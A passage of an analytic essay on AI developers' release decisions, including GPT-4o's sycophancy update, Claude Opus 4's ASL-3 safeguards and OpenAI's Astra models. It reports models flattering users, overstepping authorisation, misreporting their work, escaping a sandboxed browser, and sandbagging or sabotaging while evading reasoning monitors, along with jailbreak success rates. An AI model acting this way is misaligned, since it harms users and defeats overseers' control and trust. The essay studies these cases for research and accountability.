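The cybernetic approach explains most of this. Every signal that OpenAI measured was within the acceptable range, and a danger that its staff had discussed did not affect the decision because no release test covered it. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in a blog post that he thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials outweigh the testers' doubts (Willison 2025). But an organization that followed a purely cybernetic process would not have discussed those doubts, since no rule required anyone to act on them. Somebody at OpenAI weighed a vague warning against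 good results, as an analytic decision-maker would, and probably gave the results too much weight.

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose 10 percent of updates have a serious fault in behaviour, and testers sense something wrong with 60 percent of the faulty updates and 20 percent of the sound ones. If testers doubt an update, the chance that it is faulty rises from 10 to 25 percent. Good user ratings should lower that chance only if users like faulty updates less often than sound ones, and the opposite may be true when the fault is flattery. If users like 90 percent of flattering updates but only 60 percent of sound ones, good ratings raise the chance of a fault further, to 33 percent.

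The launch can still be defended on analytic grounds. OpenAI could reverse it quickly, so releasing the update and watching the results may have looked like a low-risk way to learn. The company detected the fault and withdrew the update within a week, but it could not undo any rash decisions users had made in the meantime with the model's encouragement.

On a cognitive reading, OpenAI staff believed that whatever users liked was good for them, so they treated the testers' doubts as a matter of taste. Some testers were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. But the evidence that staff believed this comes from an account OpenAI wrote after the failure, when it was also explaining why it had trusted users' ratings.

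The most useful missing record is what testers wrote about earlier updates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If testers had found most of them slightly off, the company could learn very little from their doubts this time, but if they had never complained before, the launch is much harder to defend as a careful comparison of outcomes.

Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. In cybernetic terms, it added a feedback variable, which should catch a repeat of this fault but not a different fault that nobody measures. OpenAI also promised to treat bad behaviour by a model as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the metrics looked good. That could catch an unmeasured fault if someone is willing to block a launch on such evidence. The company also planned to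 let volunteers try some updates before release.

### Claude Opus 4's safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had already prepared, after a warning it could not interpret with confidence. It had released all its earlier models under the less strict ASL-2. The ASL-3 protections aim to stop people from using a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to prevent capable criminals from stealing its weights.

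Anthropic had not determined whether the new model needed these protections. In its announcement, quoted in Longterm Wiki, the company called the step "precautionary and provisional". It had clearly ruled out the risk for every earlier model but could not do so for this one, and wanted to study it further. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* adds that Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told *TIME* that the model was better than its predecessors at advising novices on making biological weapons in internal tests.

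Anthropic released the model with new protections instead of keeping the old ones or waiting for the study. The new protections include automatic filters that check requests and answers for dangerous weapons information, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the model's very large weights. The filters use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic said it might loosen the protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

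The analytic approach easily explains this choice. Suppose the safeguards would leave the company and its users 2 units worse off, but would prevent 50 units of expected harm if the model is above the threshold. They are then worth having if there is more than a 4 percent chance that the model is above it. Anthropic did not have to establish whether the model was above the threshold, and a study would have been of little use unless its result could have brought the chance below 4 percent.

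A company that followed its rules without comparing anything would also have applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described its policy as requiring them if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. On a plain reading, the second condition covered Claude Opus 4, so the precaution Anthropic presented as voluntary may have been compulsory. The rule also required the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold before using weaker protections, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch the engineers found themselves having to prove that the rocket would fail.

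Anthropic's preparations fit the analytic approach better than its decision to release the model does. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3 protections, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started work on them then because it expected a coming model to need them. A cybernetic organization would have waited until a test result crossed the threshold. Anthropic therefore seems to have relied on forecasts when it wrote its plans, but it may have simply followed those plans when it released the model.

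A cognitive explanation would be that Anthropic wanted both to compete at the frontier and to be careful, and that releasing the model with stronger safeguards let staff believe they had done both. In explaining the release, the company compared the new safeguards only with the old ones, not with waiting. This is weak evidence for the explanation, since staff may have discussed a delay and left it out of the announcement. The company's critics did not see the release as proof of general caution, and Obsolete argued that Anthropic was retreating from its earlier promises.

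A historian deciding between these explanations would want dated test scores, the score at which the rule applied, and any document that discussed delay. The most useful document would be a note by someone who believed that the rule did not require ASL-3 safeguards but that they were worth adopting anyway.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took about four weeks to go from its first warning about GPT-6 Astra to releasing the model.

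| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities |
| 7 August | Announced this, tightened its controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for later versions, which it had held back after a security incident in July |
| 1 September | Named Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
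| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations |
| 9 September | Published further limits on what its tests of the model's behaviour could show |

In August, OpenAI defined a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general aim. By September the company had much better evidence that Astra could do this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on a test that used known software flaws. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so staff built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In other trials, it broke out of a protected web browser and took control of a well-defended operating system.

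OpenAI decided to sell a version of GPT-6 Astra with restricted cyber abilities widely, and to give the full abilities to a small group of testers and later to people who defend computer systems. It could instead have kept the model for its own staff, offered it only to selected customers or delayed it further. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company would not say when it would release the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the first organisations got access two days later and that paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days.

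The design of the release looks analytic. OpenAI gave the most dangerous features to the people most likely to use them for defence, and it accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt harmless work. It also built a second test because the first might be misleading, as someone who meant to revise an estimate would. But OpenAI did not publish an estimate of the remaining risk or of what would have been lost by waiting another month. It said only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

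In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83 percent chance of getting through at least once. Other safeguards, such as separate filters and restrictions on suspicious accounts, would stop some of those attempts, so a decision-maker comparing outcomes would want an estimate of how often attempts get past all the safeguards combined.

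The cybernetic approach explains the events of August well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's framework required safeguards even for internal use, and OpenAI applied them as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level. But much of the response went beyond existing procedures, because staff had to write stricter controls and build a monitoring system over several weeks.

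The cybernetic approach also draws attention to a danger that had no threshold. Models like Astra write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI monitors this text for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI still released it, which fits the prediction that bad news will not stop a release if no rule requires it to. However, the company did not ignore the problem, since it measured it, published the results and added monitoring for customers' use.

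OpenAI responded that Astra was less likely to misbehave in the first place. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a fall in flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour if monitoring has become harder. For example, if each model caused 100 serious incidents and monitors caught 80 of the older model's but only 40 of the newer one's, the number of flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. Harder monitoring probably reduced the actual number of flags by less than this, because the evidence of evasion came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade.

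A cognitive explanation would focus on how OpenAI's leaders interpreted this news. Fast Company Middle East reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, thought it natural for more capable models to reveal less of their work in plain language. Someone who wanted to keep believing the model was safe could use this idea to explain away the finding. But Pachocki also said the company needed new ways to make models show more of their work, so he was not simply dismissing the finding.

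OpenAI also relied heavily on the results of tests that gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original setting, while Astra never tried. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It also advised readers to consider the results alongside evidence that the model can tell when someone is testing it. These additions may mean that staff were more confident before the launch than the tests justified, or only that they were stating their existing doubts more clearly.

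Outside evidence was less reassuring. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its public release, without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and found that the model exceeded its authority in simulations more often than earlier models did.

The missing records are mostly dates, including when OpenAI received the institute's findings and when it chose 3 September for the launch. If the findings arrived before the launch, a historian would also need to know whether anyone revised an estimate because of them. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind the pace of its rivals, so the company had a commercial reason to hurry. If staff chose the date before they finished judging the safeguards, they may have been checking a scheduled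 release rather than deciding whether to release or wait.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and what followed

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives the fullest account of what staff found. The model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and misreported what it had done. It had also become better at persisting with difficult tasks. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the *Wall Street Journal* did not name.

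Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in terms that fit two different approaches to decision-making. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that anything to do with safety involves "a trade-off", which fits an analytic approach. OpenAI wanted a model that would persist with hard tasks, but persistence also made it more likely to go beyond what the user had authorised. Jain also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which describes a noncompensatory rule like the first stage of Mintz's poliheuristic theory.

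To tell whether OpenAI applied a minimum standard or traded one goal off against another, a researcher would need to know whether a larger improvement elsewhere could have led it to release GPT-6.1 with the same faults. If OpenAI would still have cancelled the model had it been twice as useful, the company was applying a minimum standard. Otherwise, it was weighing the faults against the model's usefulness.

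The model's predecessor may also have acted as a reference point. OpenAI had just told customers that GPT-6 Astra was its best-behaved model, so any decline would look like a loss. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol stays within its authority 80 percent of the time, GPT-6 Astra 95 percent and GPT-6.1 Astra 90 percent. OpenAI would have welcomed a 90 percent model in July and rejected it in September, even though the model was equally safe. An analytic company could also reject it in September, because customers already had a better alternative. The available evidence does not include the actual scores or a document showing whether OpenAI set its minimum before seeing them.

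A cognitive explanation would start with the summer's security incidents, in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their limits and reached outside systems. Staff who had come to see this as the central danger would pay particular attention to a model that exceeded its authority, which would also explain why they took a moderate decline so seriously. But the same behaviour from a new model was strong evidence of a real problem, so an analytic decision-maker would have paid attention to it too.

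OpenAI released a replacement for the cancelled model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the *Journal*'s report. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model was rated Critical for cyber capabilities and High for biology and chemistry. It was also OpenAI's first public model to be rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. The company widened its monitoring and tightened its filters.

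The speed of the replacement suggests that caution cost OpenAI only a few weeks of sales. An analytic company needs much less evidence of danger to accept a short delay than a long one. To find out whether the delay made customers safer, a researcher would have to compare GPT-6.2's results with GPT-6.1's on the same two evaluations. Neither InfoCity nor Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives that comparison.

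### Explaining the caution of late 2026

OpenAI delayed one model and cancelled another within two months, and in late September it paused the training of its most capable models. New evidence, crossed thresholds, changed beliefs and outside pressure could each have led to these decisions.

Thresholds explain the August controls well but the other decisions poorly. The reported reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra concerned its conduct, not a new level of dangerous capability. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it did reach a new level, High for self-improvement. However, OpenAI also requires models to pass behavioural evaluations before wide internal use, and GPT-6.1 may have failed a similar evaluation.

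If new evidence made OpenAI cautious, it should have been cautious about the systems in which it had found faults, and less so once it had repaired them. The pause in training broadly fits this. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company set agents to look for ways out of its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October. It also cut off internet access during training. Meanwhile, it kept developing products based on GPT-6 Astra. On 29 September, the day after the news about GPT-6.1, it updated the system card to describe always-on agents that used the older model. General alarm about capable agents would have been a reason to hold those agents back as well.

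Changes in belief are harder to assess. In September Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, both called for slower AI development. If Altman had fundamentally changed his mind about the pace, OpenAI would probably have stayed slow after making its repairs, but it resumed training after 11 days and released a more capable model seven weeks later. It seems more likely that views at OpenAI changed in a narrower way. Its leaders may have come to worry more about models acting without permission, in addition to criminals misusing them.

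Outside pressure is the hardest to separate from new evidence, because both can have the same effect on a company that compares outcomes. Suppose a release would earn a developer $2 billion but has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. If the developer counts only a tenth of that loss, its expected loss is $1 billion and it releases the model. New evidence that triples the risk raises the expected loss to $3 billion, so the developer waits. The developer also waits if the risk stays at 1 percent but public anger makes it expect to bear three-tenths of the loss.

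OpenAI was certainly under pressure. The press and outside experts were scrutinizing it after the incidents, and the news about GPT-6.1 came out the day before its annual developer conference, when many people would be paying attention. Cancelling one model was a fairly easy way to look responsible. The delay in announcing the restart could also suggest concern for appearances. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* shows that OpenAI announced it in late October, about three weeks after it happened. But the company may have wanted to fix the weaknesses, and let suppliers fix theirs, before describing them in public.

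Commercial pressure, however, favored release. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that it released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Delaying a product hurts a company in that position, although another incident might hurt it more.

New evidence best explains the cancellation and the training pause, because both followed specific faults and OpenAI did not apply the same caution to everything it sold. Pressure probably made the company less willing to tolerate those faults. A risk estimate dated before the incidents became public would help show how much evidence and pressure each contributed.

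### What outsiders cannot see

OpenAI made three of these four decisions, and all four became well known because something unusual happened, so they cannot show how often developers calculate, follow routines or defend beliefs. They also are not evidence of how Google DeepMind or Meta make decisions.

The reasons given for these decisions come mainly from the companies themselves. A developer explaining a failure may prefer to blame a gap in its tests rather than admit that it rushed, and one explaining a launch has customers to reassure. For GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders rely largely on one executive's remarks to one newspaper. They do not yet have internal records comparable to the Dutch cabinet's minutes on the Multilateral Force.

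Dissent is especially hard to trace. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this. They had warned colleagues about new designs that could make AI systems harder to understand or control, and said they never received a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

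Whichever side is right, the dismissals may make future decisions harder to study. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". The investigators also found that some of the researchers had set messages to delete automatically. Staff may have good reasons to do that, but a historian who finds no written objections could wrongly conclude that everyone agreed.

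Outside examiners see more than the public does, but they do not see everything. Anthropic has agreed to give staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's, although it advised its employees not to discuss the internal design of its models with METR's staff. OpenAI let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examine its safety systems but, according to METR, removed some of the findings that METR could share.

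Uneventful releases leave the smallest record. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it gave little detail about what was new in the release notes. If users had not noticed the model's flattery, outsiders would probably never have learned that the testers thought something was wrong.
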